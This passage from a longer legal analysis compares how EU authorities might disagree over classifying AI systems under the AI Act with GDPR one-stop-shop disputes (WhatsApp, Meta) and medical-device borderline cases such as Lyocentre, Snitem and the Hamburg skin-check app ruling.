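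That analogy is imperfect because in SCHUFA the Court was interpreting what counts as a decision under the GDPR, and its answer depended heavily on how the lender used the score. Classification under Annex III depends on what the provider intended the software for, and a provider that sells accident simulations abroad may never have considered their use in a Bulgarian court. Point 8 offers a better argument because it includes AI intended for use on a judicial authority's "behalf", and a court-appointed expert arguably works on the court's behalf. But this argument still helps only if the provider intended such use, or if the expert gave the software a new purpose by adapting it.

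The Court may not rule on any of this. The last two of the ten questions ask whether a national court can seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began before it applied. If the Court answers no to either, it has little reason to answer the first question. The legislators have since made that outcome more likely by postponing the Annex III rules.

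Even a full answer from the Court of Justice might not settle what counts as an AI system. The Bulgarian court describes the software as a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", a description that could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The Court of Justice could interpret point 8 on the assumption that the software is AI and leave the Bulgarian court to check whether it is, because in such cases the Court of Justice interprets EU law and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts.

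In July 2025, the same Bulgarian court, the Sofia District Court, sent the Court of Justice further questions in a case between Yettel and the same customer. The Court of Justice dismissed them as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026). The Bulgarian court had not given enough information about why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to the national law in the case. A court that wants a ruling on classification will therefore have to explain what the software does and why its own judgment depends on whether the software is AI or high-risk.

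## What does the GDPR's one-stop-shop record show?

The GDPR has a record of decided disputes between national authorities, which the AI Act lacks. Since May 2018, the GDPR's one-stop-shop has given companies a single lead authority for cross-border cases and let the other authorities concerned object to its draft decisions. Disagreements over a draft have rarely gone to a vote, but each time one did, the lead authority had to change its draft.

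### From lead authority to binding decision

Suppose the Irish company that sells the hiring tool also stores applicants' CVs from Ireland, Italy and Denmark and uses them to improve its software. An applicant in Milan complains to the Italian data protection authority. Under Article 56 of the GDPR, the authority in the country of the company's main establishment takes the lead. The main establishment is typically the company's central administration or the place where it makes key decisions about data, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The Irish Commission would therefore lead, and the Italian authority would forward the complaint to it and act as the intermediary with the applicant.

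Under Article 60, the Irish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. Any of them can reply with a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft misses an infringement or proposes too small a fine. The Irish authority must then either accept the objection and circulate a revised draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). The EDPB's voting members are the heads of the national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions.

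Article 65 gives the EDPB one month from receiving a complete file to decide by a two-thirds majority. Its chair can add a month in a complex case. If the members still have not decided, they have two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. The Irish regulator must then adopt a final decision that follows the EDPB's, even if it disagrees.

An authority that needs to act urgently may use Article 66. Italy could restrict the company's use of the data in Italy for up to three months without Ireland's agreement. If it wanted a lasting measure, it would have to ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or an urgent binding decision. The EDPB would have to issue either one within two weeks of receiving a complete file.

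### Few disputes reach a vote

The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) gives totals for roughly the first five and a half years. The figures for cases and draft decisions run to 3 November 2023.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cross-border cases registered | Almost 2,400 |
| Draft decisions by lead authorities | About 1,500 |
| Relevant and reasoned objections | 289 |
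| Binding decisions settling a dispute | 9 |

The EDPB therefore had to settle disputes over about 0.6% of draft decisions. Even if every objection had concerned a different draft, fewer than one in five drafts would have drawn an objection. The real share must be lower, because eight authorities objected to a single draft, the one on WhatsApp.

Some authorities object much more readily than others. German authorities raised 101 of the 289 objections and reached agreement on only 15% of theirs, whereas Poland reached agreement on all of its objections. Germany has regional as well as federal data protection authorities, which partly explains why it raised so many. The number of objections therefore depends on who reviews a draft as well as on how unclear the law is.

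Cross-border work has since grown. The EDPB's *Clarity in action* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records 414 new cross-border cases that year and 1,299 procedures under Article 60, of which 572 were final decisions. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, puts the 2024 figures at 350 cases and 982 procedures. The EDPB adopted no binding decisions in either year, so the total at the end of 2025 was still nine.

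The EDPB takes the absence of binding decisions as a sign of growing consensus. A Microsoft case from 2025 supports this. Microsoft had suspended a customer's account, refused to give the customer a copy of the data in it and then deleted the data. When Ireland circulated its draft decision, another authority objected. The two negotiated a revised draft, which all the authorities accepted, and Ireland reprimanded Microsoft for two infringements. Disagreements settled this way don't appear in the count of binding decisions.

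But many cross-border cases end without testing whether authorities agree on the law. In 2025, Ireland sent 163 notices of amicable settlements through the Article 60 procedure, compared with 88 provisional decisions, 28 dismissals and 7 final decisions. If a company settles a complaint by giving the complainant their data, the authorities have little left to disagree about.

### Are hashed phone numbers personal data?

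WhatsApp's only EU establishment was in Dublin, so Ireland led the investigation into whether the company told people enough about how it used their data. The EDPB's *Binding decision 1/2021 on the dispute arisen on the draft decision* (2021) describes how Ireland opened the inquiry on 10 December 2018, after complaints from individuals and a request from the German federal authority.

One dispute was about a WhatsApp feature that checked which of a user's contacts were on the service. If a user turned it on, WhatsApp processed the phone numbers in that person's address book, including those of people who had never used the service. It then applied "lossy hashing" to the non-users' numbers, which converts each number into a code and discards some of the information. If the codes were anonymous, WhatsApp could keep them without following the GDPR. The authorities had to decide whether the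 law applied to the codes, much as authorities under the AI Act must decide whether a points table is an AI system.

Ireland concluded in its draft decision that the codes were not personal data, according to the law firm Erdem & Erdem. The EDPB decided that they were. *Lessons from EDPB binding decision*, a page by the privacy software vendor TrustArc, quotes the central finding, which covers the codes "together with the associated users' phone numbers". In data protection law, WhatsApp had pseudonymised the numbers but not anonymised them, meaning that somebody could still use other information to recover the hidden identities.

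To see why the link to users matters, suppose ten phone numbers all produce the same code. The code alone does not reveal which of the ten WhatsApp received. But if the list also shows which three users had that number in their address books, anyone who knows those users could probably work out whose number it was.

The hashing dispute was one of several. Two German authorities and those of France, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Portugal raised objections. Ireland offered compromises on 1 April 2021, and Italy withdrew one objection because it found the explanation persuasive. No single compromise satisfied everyone, so Ireland followed none of the remaining objections and referred them all to the EDPB, which ruled on 28 July.

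Officials within the Irish authority had also disagreed about WhatsApp's privacy notice before authorities in any other country saw the case. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on its "legitimate interests" to use data must tell people what those interests are. The Irish investigator read this together with the duty to explain the purposes of the processing and proposed finding that WhatsApp had breached both. The Irish decision-maker assessed the two duties separately and found that WhatsApp had breached only the duty to explain the purposes. Mondaq's *Data protection key findings from the EDPB's WhatsApp Ireland decision* reports that the EDPB found that WhatsApp had also breached the duty to state its legitimate interests.

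Ireland had proposed a fine of €30–50 million, but the final fine was €225 million, according to Mondaq's *Transparency matters*. The EDPB also found the additional breach and told Ireland to reassess the fine, so hashing alone does not explain the increase.

The courts have not yet decided whether the EDPB was right. In December 2022, the EU's General Court dismissed WhatsApp's challenge to the EDPB's decision without examining its merits. It reasoned that the decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp could challenge Ireland's final decision in a national court. On 10 February 2026, the Court of Justice reversed that ruling (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR*, press release, 2026). It held that the EDPB's decision directly affected WhatsApp because it bound the national authorities and left them no discretion over the result. The case went back to the General Court,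 which must now consider whether WhatsApp broke the law.

According to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026), WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the EDPB an "unelected authority". The ruling lets a company ask the EU courts to review the decision that settled a dispute between authorities, as well as asking a national court to review the authority that carried it out.

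### The same codes in different hands

The EDPB's finding about WhatsApp concerned codes held together with users' phone numbers. If WhatsApp had given a university only the codes, with no way to obtain the phone numbers, the university could not have used the method with the three address books. An authority could then reasonably treat the codes as personal data at WhatsApp but not at the university. Two authorities that reached these different answers would not be contradicting each other, because WhatsApp and the university would have different means of identifying people.

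The authorities have not settled how far this reasoning goes. On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P). The SRB is the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. The EDPB had intervened in support of the EDPS. In December, more than 100 people from companies, associations, law firms and universities attended an EDPB event on what the ruling means for anonymised and pseudonymised data.

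This reasoning is more useful for the AI Act's high-risk test, where a deployer's use can change the result, than for its definition of an AI system, which depends mainly on how developers built the software.

### Can a contract justify personalised advertising?

In their dispute over Meta's advertising, the authorities disagreed about what a legal rule meant, not about how a technology worked. Article 6 of the GDPR requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. One basis is that the use is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, argued that its terms of service were such a contract. Complainants supported by NOYB, an Austrian privacy group, challenged this.

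Ireland initially accepted Meta's position. *Irish Data Protection Commission forced into u-turn on Meta’s breaches*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that in preliminary drafts from 2021 the Irish authority saw nothing to stop Meta from relying on contract for personalised advertising if advertising was a "core part" of the service. It took a similar view of WhatsApp relying on contract to improve the service and maintain security. It did not think Meta had to show that performing the contract would be impossible without using the data.

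One argument for this reading is that Facebook's business depends on personalised advertising, and users accept terms that describe it when they sign up. But if a company can make any use of data "necessary" by writing it into the contract, the requirement limits very little. A user who joins Facebook to see friends' photographs could still see them next to advertisements that weren't based on the user's personal data.

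On 5 December 2022, the EDPB rejected Ireland's view. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued EDPB Binding Decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland’s Facebook behavioural advertising processing*, the EDPB found that personalised advertising was not essential to Facebook's service and told Ireland to add a breach of Article 6 to its decision. Ireland adopted its final decisions on 31 December. It fined Meta €210 million over Facebook and €180 million over Instagram, according to the EDPB's *Ireland* (2023).

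In its decision on Facebook, the Data Protection Commission (2023) notes that the EDPB "directed changes to certain of the positions" in its draft. The lead authority therefore had to issue, under its own name, a conclusion it had argued against. Meta has challenged the EDPB's decisions on all three services, and those cases were still pending when the EDPB published its 2025 report. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, expects the 2026 WhatsApp ruling to let Meta's challenges proceed.

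The EDPB also ordered Ireland to open new investigations into whether the three services processed special categories of data, such as information about health or religion. Ireland challenged the order in the General Court, arguing that the EDPB could settle disputes about the issues in a draft decision but could not require an authority to investigate others.

The General Court ruled against Ireland on 29 January 2025. It held that an objection can concern the scope of an investigation, so the EDPB can tell a lead authority to widen it, investigate again if necessary and circulate a further draft. If the EDPB lacked this power, a lead authority could avoid a dispute by leaving the most contentious facts out of its inquiry.

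A complainant in the Facebook case also asked to see the EDPB's file on the dispute. The EDPB refused, saying its decision had not harmed the complainant. In July 2025, the General Court ruled that the right to see a file does not depend on being harmed by the decision. The European Commission has appealed. If the ruling stands, complainants will find it easier to learn what the authorities disagreed about.

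### Urgent measures, and companies with no lead authority

Authorities have rarely used the urgency procedure. By the time of the European Commission's 2024 report, authorities in only five countries (Germany, Finland, Italy, Norway and Spain) had taken provisional measures under Article 66. Two authorities had then asked the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, and one had succeeded.

The unsuccessful request came from Hamburg in 2021. After WhatsApp changed its privacy policy, the Hamburg authority banned Facebook from processing WhatsApp users' data and asked the EDPB to make the ban final. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts its first urgent binding decision*, the EDPB refused because the evidence did not show an infringement or the necessary urgency. The successful request, in 2023, again concerned Meta's advertising. The EDPB ordered final measures against Meta's reliance on contract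 and legitimate interests as legal bases, and Meta has challenged that decision too.

These two results suggest that the urgent route works better for enforcing a position the EDPB has already taken than for opening a new dispute. By the time of the 2023 case, the EDPB had already rejected contract as a legal basis for Meta's advertising, whereas Hamburg asked it to establish an infringement for the first time. But there are only two cases, so this may be a coincidence.

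The one-stop-shop does not apply to a company with no establishment in the EU, because no national authority can act as lead. Each authority can investigate on its own, without having to circulate a draft decision to the others under Article 60. Several AI companies have been in this position. The EDPB set up a taskforce on ChatGPT and extended it in 2025 to cover generative AI. Its members exchange information about investigations into companies without a European establishment and try to coordinate what they tell the public, but the taskforce has no power under its mandate to impose a common answer.

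By contrast, X has an Irish company, so Ireland leads the inquiry it announced in 2025 into the use of European users' data to train X's AI models. If two companies trained similar models on similar data, one could therefore face an investigation under a single lead authority, while the other could face a separate investigation by each interested authority. For most AI systems, the AI Act is closer to the second case, because any national authority can review a product on its own market.

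### Delay and Ireland's role

A large share of cross-border enforcement depends on Ireland because so many technology companies have their main European establishment there. By the end of 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission had received 2,189 cross-border complaints and was the lead authority for 1,927 of them, two-thirds of which came through authorities in other countries. According to *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines*, a report by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Ireland has imposed eight of the ten largest GDPR fines. Its four fines in 2025 made up about 46% of the total value of GDPR fines that year. Slovakia imposed 542 fines, worth less than €0.5 million in total.

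This concentration means that a slow or lenient approach in Dublin affects people throughout the EU. Critics accuse the Irish authority of both.

The evidence of delay is strong. At the end of 2025, 408 of the complaints for which Ireland was the lead authority remained open. Ireland received 315 such complaints that year and concluded 208, so the backlog was growing. RTÉ also reports that 111 complaints to the Irish authority from 2018 to 2020 were still unresolved, along with 102 from 2021 and 155 from 2022. RTÉ's figures include purely Irish complaints.

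The Irish authority's record shows improvement. It had concluded 79% of the cross-border complaints it led, and the 208 it concluded in 2025 were 43% more than the year before. New cases of all kinds rose by 45% to 16,160, and the authority reports that people increasingly used AI to write long and sometimes inaccurate complaints. According to the European Commission's 2024 report, Ireland is among the five countries where authorities took a median of three months or less to handle a complaint.

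These figures are compatible. A median shows how long a typical complaint takes, and most complaints are simple, such as one about a company ignoring a request for personal data. The median shows almost nothing about the slowest cases, which are likely to include disputes over points of law.

In the WhatsApp case, the dispute between authorities was the shortest of three stages. Ireland first took just over two years to produce a draft decision, during which WhatsApp commented on the investigator's draft report, the preliminary findings and the proposed penalties. The other authorities' objections, the attempted compromise and the EDPB's decision took another seven months. Litigation over whether WhatsApp could challenge that decision then lasted until February 2026.

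Companies' appeals add to the delay, as the Irish authority stresses. TikTok has appealed against its €530 million fine from 2025, and Meta has several appeals in the Irish courts. Meta asked to pause one of them until the EU courts had ruled in the WhatsApp case. The Irish authority opposed the pause, and in May 2025 the Irish Court of Appeal sided with the authority. So the authority was trying to speed up at least some of the litigation.

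The accusation of leniency is harder to judge. In both the WhatsApp and Meta disputes, Ireland's draft was more favourable to the company than the EDPB's decision. The EDPB's list of court cases shows that at least seven of its nine binding decisions concerned companies for which Ireland was the lead authority. All nine changed the lead authority's draft. However, drafts reach the EDPB only when other authorities object and the lead does not accept their objections, so these are the cases in which Ireland was most likely to differ from the others. Ireland also leads the cases against many of the largest companies, and other authorities have the most reason to examine those cases closely.

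Ireland's record fines do not fully rebut the criticism either. Its €4.04 billion total includes a €225 million fine on WhatsApp, most of which Ireland had not originally proposed. The TikTok fine is better evidence in Ireland's favour, because the other authorities accepted it without a binding decision.

The European Commission partly supports the Irish authority's view of its role. In its 2024 report, the Commission urged authorities to use dispute resolution with "due regard for the division of competence" between them, and warned that each dispute delays a remedy for the people affected. But the General Court's 2025 ruling gives the other authorities more influence over the lead authority's work than the Irish authority had argued for.

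### What the new procedural regulation changes

Many obstacles to cooperation come from differences in national procedure. Authorities had begun only five joint operations by the time of the European Commission's 2024 report, and they attributed the low number to these differences and to uncertainty about how to run joint operations. *Second report on the application of the GDPR* (Mildebrath and Faucheux, 2024), written for the European Parliament's research service, also lists difficulties in cooperation and divergent national interpretations among the continuing problems.

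Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 addresses the procedural problems. The European Commission proposed it in July 2023, and the European Parliament and the Council agreed on it in November 2025. The proposal set common rules for cross-border complaints, the complainant's role in the procedure, the rights of companies under investigation and cooperation between authorities. It also recognised amicable settlements, which some countries had not allowed. The EDPB spent part of 2025 planning how to implement the regulation.

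Common procedural rules should help when authorities disagree about who must have a hearing, or when a complaint that is valid in one country is incomplete in another. They would not have settled whether WhatsApp's codes were personal data or whether Meta could rely on contract as a legal basis, because those answers depend on the GDPR itself.

The European Commission also wanted the proposal to reduce the number of disputes that reach the EDPB. If it does, a low number of binding decisions will be weaker evidence that authorities interpret the law alike, because the authorities may be settling their differences earlier.

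### How far the comparison with AI classification goes

The 0.6% figure does not predict how often authorities will disagree about AI systems. The European Commission lists the most frequent subjects of objections under the GDPR as legal basis, transparency, data breaches, individual rights, international transfers, corrective measures and fines. Whether the GDPR applies at all is not on that list, so the statistics do not show how often authorities disagree about the scope of a law, although the hashing dispute illustrates how they can.

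Authorities under the GDPR also start from a shared draft and can ask the lead authority for the relevant information. Under the AI Act, authorities can investigate the same tool separately, so more of their disagreements could come from incomplete facts.

Under Article 81 of the AI Act, the final decision would also come from a different body, the European Commission. Objectors would have to persuade the Commission rather than most of their fellow authorities, who settle GDPR disputes by a vote in the EDPB.

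The GDPR and the AI Act differ most in how authorities can challenge a lenient decision by another authority. In the WhatsApp and Meta cases, authorities could object to Ireland's draft decisions as too lenient. The AI Act gives them no draft to object to, so if eight authorities thought Ireland was too lenient about an AI system, each would have to open its own review.

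## What do borderline disputes over medical products and software show?

Courts have ruled on how to classify particular products under medical device law, but not yet under the AI Act. In 2013 the Court of Justice accepted that the same product could be a medical device in one EU country and a medicine in another. In 2024 a German appeal court put a dermatology app in a higher risk class than its maker had chosen, largely because of how the judges read the word "provide". Such disputes also affect classification under the AI Act, because its product route makes medical AI high-risk only if the device's class requires an outside assessment.

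### A device in France, a medicine in Finland

Laboratoires Lyocentre made a vaginal capsule containing lactobacilli, bacteria meant to correct an imbalance. The company sold the capsule in Finland as a natural medicine until 2006 and afterwards as a medical device, under the name Gynocaps. It also sold the capsule as a device in Austria, Spain, Italy and France. A medical device needs a CE mark, which indicates that it meets EU requirements and lets the manufacturer sell it throughout the EU. A medicine needs a marketing authorisation from a public authority before it can be sold.

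In 2008 Finland's National Agency for Medicines decided that Gynocaps was a medicine. In *Laboratoires Lyocentre*, her opinion as the Court's independent adviser, Sharpston (2013) explains that the agency acted on its own initiative after another company notified it of a similar product. The agency classified that product as a medicine and then reviewed Gynocaps, which was already on sale. At the hearing, Lyocentre's representative said that Gynocaps was in class III, the highest of the four device classes. If so, a notified body must have approved it as a device.

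EU law separates devices from medicines by how they work. A device may not achieve its main effect by pharmacological, immunological or metabolic means. The Finnish agency concluded that the live bacteria in the capsule worked pharmacologically and metabolically, but the capsule stayed on sale as a device elsewhere.

Lyocentre appealed, and Finland's Supreme Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice whether Finland could depart from other countries' classification. The Court ruled on 3 October 2013, about five years after the agency's decision. EU Law Radar's *Case C-109/12, Lyocentre* quotes the Court's ruling that classification as a CE-marked device in one member state does not prevent another from classifying the same product differently.

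Wright, Roy and Farrell write in *European Court rules that products can be classified as both medical devices* that the Court relied on the incomplete harmonisation of EU law in this field. The Court also adopted Sharpston's explanation that authorities might differ because they may have different scientific information, assess the health risks differently or want a different level of protection. Sharpston had also argued that if every authority had to follow the first classification, whichever one acted first would in effect decide for the whole EU, although neither directive gave it that role.

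Sharpston's treatment of the tie-breaker is less convincing. Under EU medicines law, if a product may fit both definitions and there is doubt, the rules for medicines apply. If a disagreement between countries counted as doubt, Gynocaps would have become a medicine everywhere. Sharpston answered that there is no doubt when two authorities are each sure of their different conclusions. That protects each authority's independence, but it makes the tie-breaker useless when countries disagree.

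The ruling has limits. Before Finland could require a marketing authorisation, it had to investigate, under device law, whether the company had wrongly classified the capsule as a device. Within one country, two products with the same active substance and mode of action cannot in principle be classified differently, one as a device and the other as a medicine, unless a national court finds another relevant difference between them. The Finnish court had not asked which classification of Gynocaps was correct, so after five years of litigation the national authorities and courts still had to decide that question.

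Later rulings have left less room for disagreement about how a product works. In March 2025, the Court of Justice held in case C-589/23 that a substance can have a pharmacological effect even if its molecular binding is reversible, as Simmons & Simmons' *CJEU Rules on Medical Devices with Reversible Molecular Interactions* explains. A manufacturer can no longer rely on reversibility alone to keep its product classified as a medical device.

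Lyocentre only partly supports a company defending two different classifications of the same AI system. Its reasoning fits when authorities have different information, for example if one has seen how a contractor derived the council's points table and another has seen only the finished program. The rest of the reasoning fits poorly, because the Court was dealing with two directives that left national authorities some choice about protecting health. A disagreement about whether a regression infers is about the meaning of the AI Act's single definition, not about science or health policy.

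The AI Act also comes closer to the arrangement Sharpston rejected. Under Article 79(9), the first country to ban an AI system decides for the others, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months.

### When does software become a medical device?

The leading case on software is Snitem, C-329/16. France had required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Philips France and Snitem, a French association of medical technology companies, argued that some of this software was already a CE-marked medical device, so France could not demand a second approval. The companies wanted the stricter-sounding classification because one European mark would replace a national procedure.

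In its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that software is a medical device if it compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is thinking of prescribing and warns of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. The software qualifies even though it does not act on the body, because the test is the purpose the manufacturer intends.

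Software used in a hospital is not necessarily a medical device. The Court excluded software that only archives, collects or transmits data, names the generic version of a drug, or repeats the contraindications in the manufacturer's instructions. A program that only displays the manufacturer's warning "not for patients with kidney failure" is therefore not a device, but it would be one if it read a patient's blood test and warned the doctor about that patient.

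The pharmacists' prescribing engine is clearly a device on this test, since it uses a patient's kidney function to adjust a dose. Whether people wrote all 400 of its rules by hand is irrelevant under device law, but it is the main difficulty in deciding whether the engine is an AI system. Two authorities could therefore agree about the engine's medical purpose and still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to it.

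The Court also allowed manufacturers to divide their software into modules. If a hospital program contains a dose checker and a billing module, only the dose checker needs a CE mark, but the manufacturer has to identify the boundary between the two. This is more permissive than the Commission's draft guidelines on Annex III, under which several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A company used to device law might split up a hiring or lending product in the same way and then find that an authority treats the parts as one system.

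### Rule 11 and the word "provide"

Once software counts as a medical device, its class determines who checks it. A manufacturer can assess a class I device itself, but higher classes require a notified body, according to Taylor Wessing's *Zur Risikoklassifizierung von Gesundheitsapps* (2024). OpenRegulatory, a company that sells compliance software, says auditors charge €40,000–80,000 or more for a class IIa product.

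Rule 11 of the Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sets the class of most medical software:

| What the software does | Class |
|---|---|
| Provides information used for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions | IIa |
| The same, if a decision could seriously harm health or lead to surgery | IIb |
| The same, if a decision could cause death or irreversible harm | III |
| Monitors physiological processes | IIa, or IIb for vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
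| Anything else | I |

The first row causes most of the difficulty. Nearly all medical software provides information, and doctors use most of that information to make decisions. If the row covers all such software, hardly any remains in class I. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* describes class I as "a small residual category" in practice. A manufacturer that wants to stay in class I can argue that "provide" means producing new information, such as a probability of cancer, rather than passing on what a patient typed.

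The boundaries between the higher classes are also uncertain. A strict reading could put a skin app in class III, because a wrong decision about a mole can be fatal. But only the boundary between class I and class IIa normally matters for the AI Act, since classes IIa, IIb and III all involve a notified body.

### The Hamburg skin-check app

OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic run competing services in which patients photograph a skin problem and fill in a questionnaire, and a dermatologist replies with an assessment. Dermanostic had self-certified its app as a class I device. OnlineDoctor asked the Hamburg courts for an interim order to stop Dermanostic from selling the app without a certificate for class IIa or higher.

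OnlineDoctor's own software was also in class I. According to DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit*, a critical report on the dispute, OnlineDoctor assessed its software under the old directive in 2021, and a transitional rule let it stay in class I while the company sought class IIa certification. The makers of two similar apps could therefore have different duties because one app reached the market earlier. The same can happen under the AI Act's transitional exemption.

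On 10 January 2024 the Regional Court in Hamburg decided that class I was sufficient, but the Higher Regional Court reversed it on 20 June 2024 (case 3 U 3/24). According to CMS's *OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, Dermanostic argued that its app only passed on medical information, without evaluating or analysing it, and that this "simple" provision fell outside the first part of rule 11.

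The appeal court rejected the distinction between simple and qualified information because it would create uncertainty. The app gave a doctor information that was usually the only basis for the diagnosis. In the court's view, rule 11 does not require software to generate anything itself, and software that makes its own diagnoses already falls under a different rule. The court also said that a narrow reading would conflict with the regulation's aim of a high level of health protection.

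It also argued more narrowly that the app influenced what the dermatologist learned, because it chose later questions based on the patient's earlier answers. On this argument, the app delivered the result of a structured collection of medical data. The Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024), a press release from an industry association, described such software as collecting no data of its own and only forwarding patients' data in a structured form. The dispute is therefore partly about what the app does, as well as what "provide" means.

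Rule 11 applies only to software that is already a medical device, and under Snitem general-purpose software is not a device just because a hospital uses it. OpenRegulatory therefore goes too far when it objects that, if forwarding is enough, a fax machine, WhatsApp and Microsoft Word all become medical devices when doctors use them. The objection is stronger against a messaging service designed specifically for doctors and patients, because its maker might intend a medical purpose even though the software does not change the messages.

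A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* gives a better argument for the manufacturer. Article 51 of the regulation classifies devices by their intended purpose and risks, so a court should ask what risk this app adds. The dermatologist can request another photograph if the first is blurred, and no check of the software would prevent the dermatologist from misreading a clear one.

DocCheck reports an incident that could support either side. A German dermatologists' association told its members that, in a consumer test, a doctor working through Dermanostic had mistaken a melanoma for a harmless skin change and advised a visit within three months. The association was not neutral, since it was warning its members about the company. The incident shows how serious a wrong decision can be, which supports the court's concern about risk. But if the photograph and the answers were adequate,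 it was the doctor who made the error.

The adaptive questionnaire is the best reason for the court's result. Software that selects which questions a patient answers can leave out an important one, and an assessor can test for that. The court's broader reading, in which mere transfer is enough, was not needed to decide the case and is harder to justify.

### Was the app a device at all?

The court barely considered whether the app was a medical device. Neither company disputed that it was, so in civil proceedings the judges did not have to decide. CMS suspects that Dermanostic wanted device status for commercial reasons, such as reimbursement by public health insurers and access to their tenders. Both companies had applied for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a German health insurer. A manufacturer that wants device status for such reasons gains most from the lowest class, which lets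 it enter the market without paying for a notified body.

There are reasonable arguments that the app was not a device. Snitem does not count software that only transmits data as a device. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which national authorities prepare guidance with the Commission, lists telemedicine among communication systems in its document on software. OpenRegulatory also cites the EU's manual of borderline cases, which treats an app for preventing sexually transmitted infections as a means of communication and not as a device. Users of that app enter laboratory results, learn what to do next and can inform their partners.

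The comparison is imperfect because nobody uses the infection app to get a diagnosis from a doctor. Still, a careful authority could have found some support for placing Dermanostic's app outside device law, in class I or in class IIa.

After the ruling, the company changed the app's stated purpose. DocCheck reports that the app stayed online as a self-certified class I product for "improving patient management". The company's *Medical Device* page now describes the dermanostic app as a CE-marked class IIa device. The company treats some features as having no medical purpose, including one that tells users whether their skin is dry or oily. Snitem permits separating these from the medical features. No later court ruling appears to have settled whether forwarding information is enough for class IIa.

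The MDCG revised its software guidance in June 2025, a year after the ruling, but left the structure of rule 11 unchanged. A draft from the previous month still listed telemedicine under communication systems. According to OpenRegulatory's newsletter, the revision added an example of class I software, which consultants welcomed as proof that the category exists. The newsletter called the position of class I software a "mess" that had lasted since 2020. In April 2026 the group also replaced its October 2021 general guidance on device classes (Eglovitch and Al-Faruque, 2026, *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN, and supply disruptions*).

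A competitor brought the case, and no authority had to act first. CMS calls German competition law a sharp weapon, particularly because courts can issue interim orders quickly, and considers it unusual by international standards. If German courts allow similar claims under the AI Act, a company that sells a registered high-risk hiring tool could sue a rival that claims the Article 6(3) exemption. The first classification rulings might then come from civil courts, which would consider only the points the two companies dispute, as the Hamburg court did.

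### From device class to high-risk status

The European Commission writes in its draft guidelines that the AI Act builds on a product's classification under the law for its sector, and does not determine or change the product's risk profile. Disagreements about a medical device's class therefore extend to its high-risk status under the Act.

Suppose a skin app works like Dermanostic's, but a model trained on past consultations chooses the follow-up questions. The app is then very probably an AI system. This is how its status under the product route would follow from device law:

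| Answer under device law | Notified body | Status under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | No | Not high-risk |
| Class I | Usually no | Usually not high-risk |
| Class IIa or higher | Yes | High-risk |

Between January and June 2024, the two Hamburg courts would have moved this app from the second row to the third with no change to its code. If dermatologists had written every question and branch by hand, the app might not be an AI system. It would then need a notified body in class IIa, but the AI Act would impose no duties.

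The manufacturer could also argue that the regulated product is the whole app, and that the model is only a component for choosing questions and has no safety function. An authority would answer that a model can endanger a patient if it leaves out the question of whether a mole has bled. The manufacturer might reply that the dermatologist can always ask, and so provides a separate safeguard like the sensor that shuts off the gas in boiler A. That reply is weaker here than for the boiler, because a dermatologist who doesn't know that an answer is missing has no reason to ask for it.

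The Digital Omnibus on AI changes little in this example beyond delaying the app's high-risk duties until August 2028. The new Article 6(1a) would help with a component that only books appointments, but not with one whose failure could hide a symptom. Article 6(1c) would not help either, because a class IIa assessment is about health and safety.

The pending revision of medical device law could matter more. Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission's proposal of 16 December 2025 would adjust some classification rules to reduce "unwarranted up‑classification". If the revised rules returned software like the skin app to class I, the app would usually leave the AI Act's high-risk category too, without any amendment to that Act. A stricter rule 11 would enlarge the category.

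Legislators could also keep the classes and reduce their consequences. One section of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws, covers cars. If legislators moved medical device law to that section, class IIa software with AI would still be labelled high-risk, but most of its requirements would have to come from device law.

### How device authorities try to agree

National device authorities consult each other through a procedure they agreed at a meeting in Helsinki in October 2002. MDCG's *Helsinki Procedure 2021* (2021) sets out the current version. An authority that cannot settle a case from the law, precedent or guidance sends the others a form describing the product, the manufacturer's intended purpose and the authority's proposed answer. It removes the company and product names from any supporting documents it attaches.

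The other authorities have a month to reply. If more than 75% of those giving an opinion agree, the first authority drafts an entry for the borderline manual, consults industry and other observers, and puts the text to a vote. The whole process is meant to take five months and two weeks, plus the time to publish.

Without early agreement, the authorities and observers have two more months to submit arguments, and the authorities then discuss the case at a meeting. If every step took its full time and a meeting was available as soon as the rules allowed, a successful case would take about nine and a half months. A case is archived if the authority that started it does nothing for more than three months and doesn't ask for an extension.

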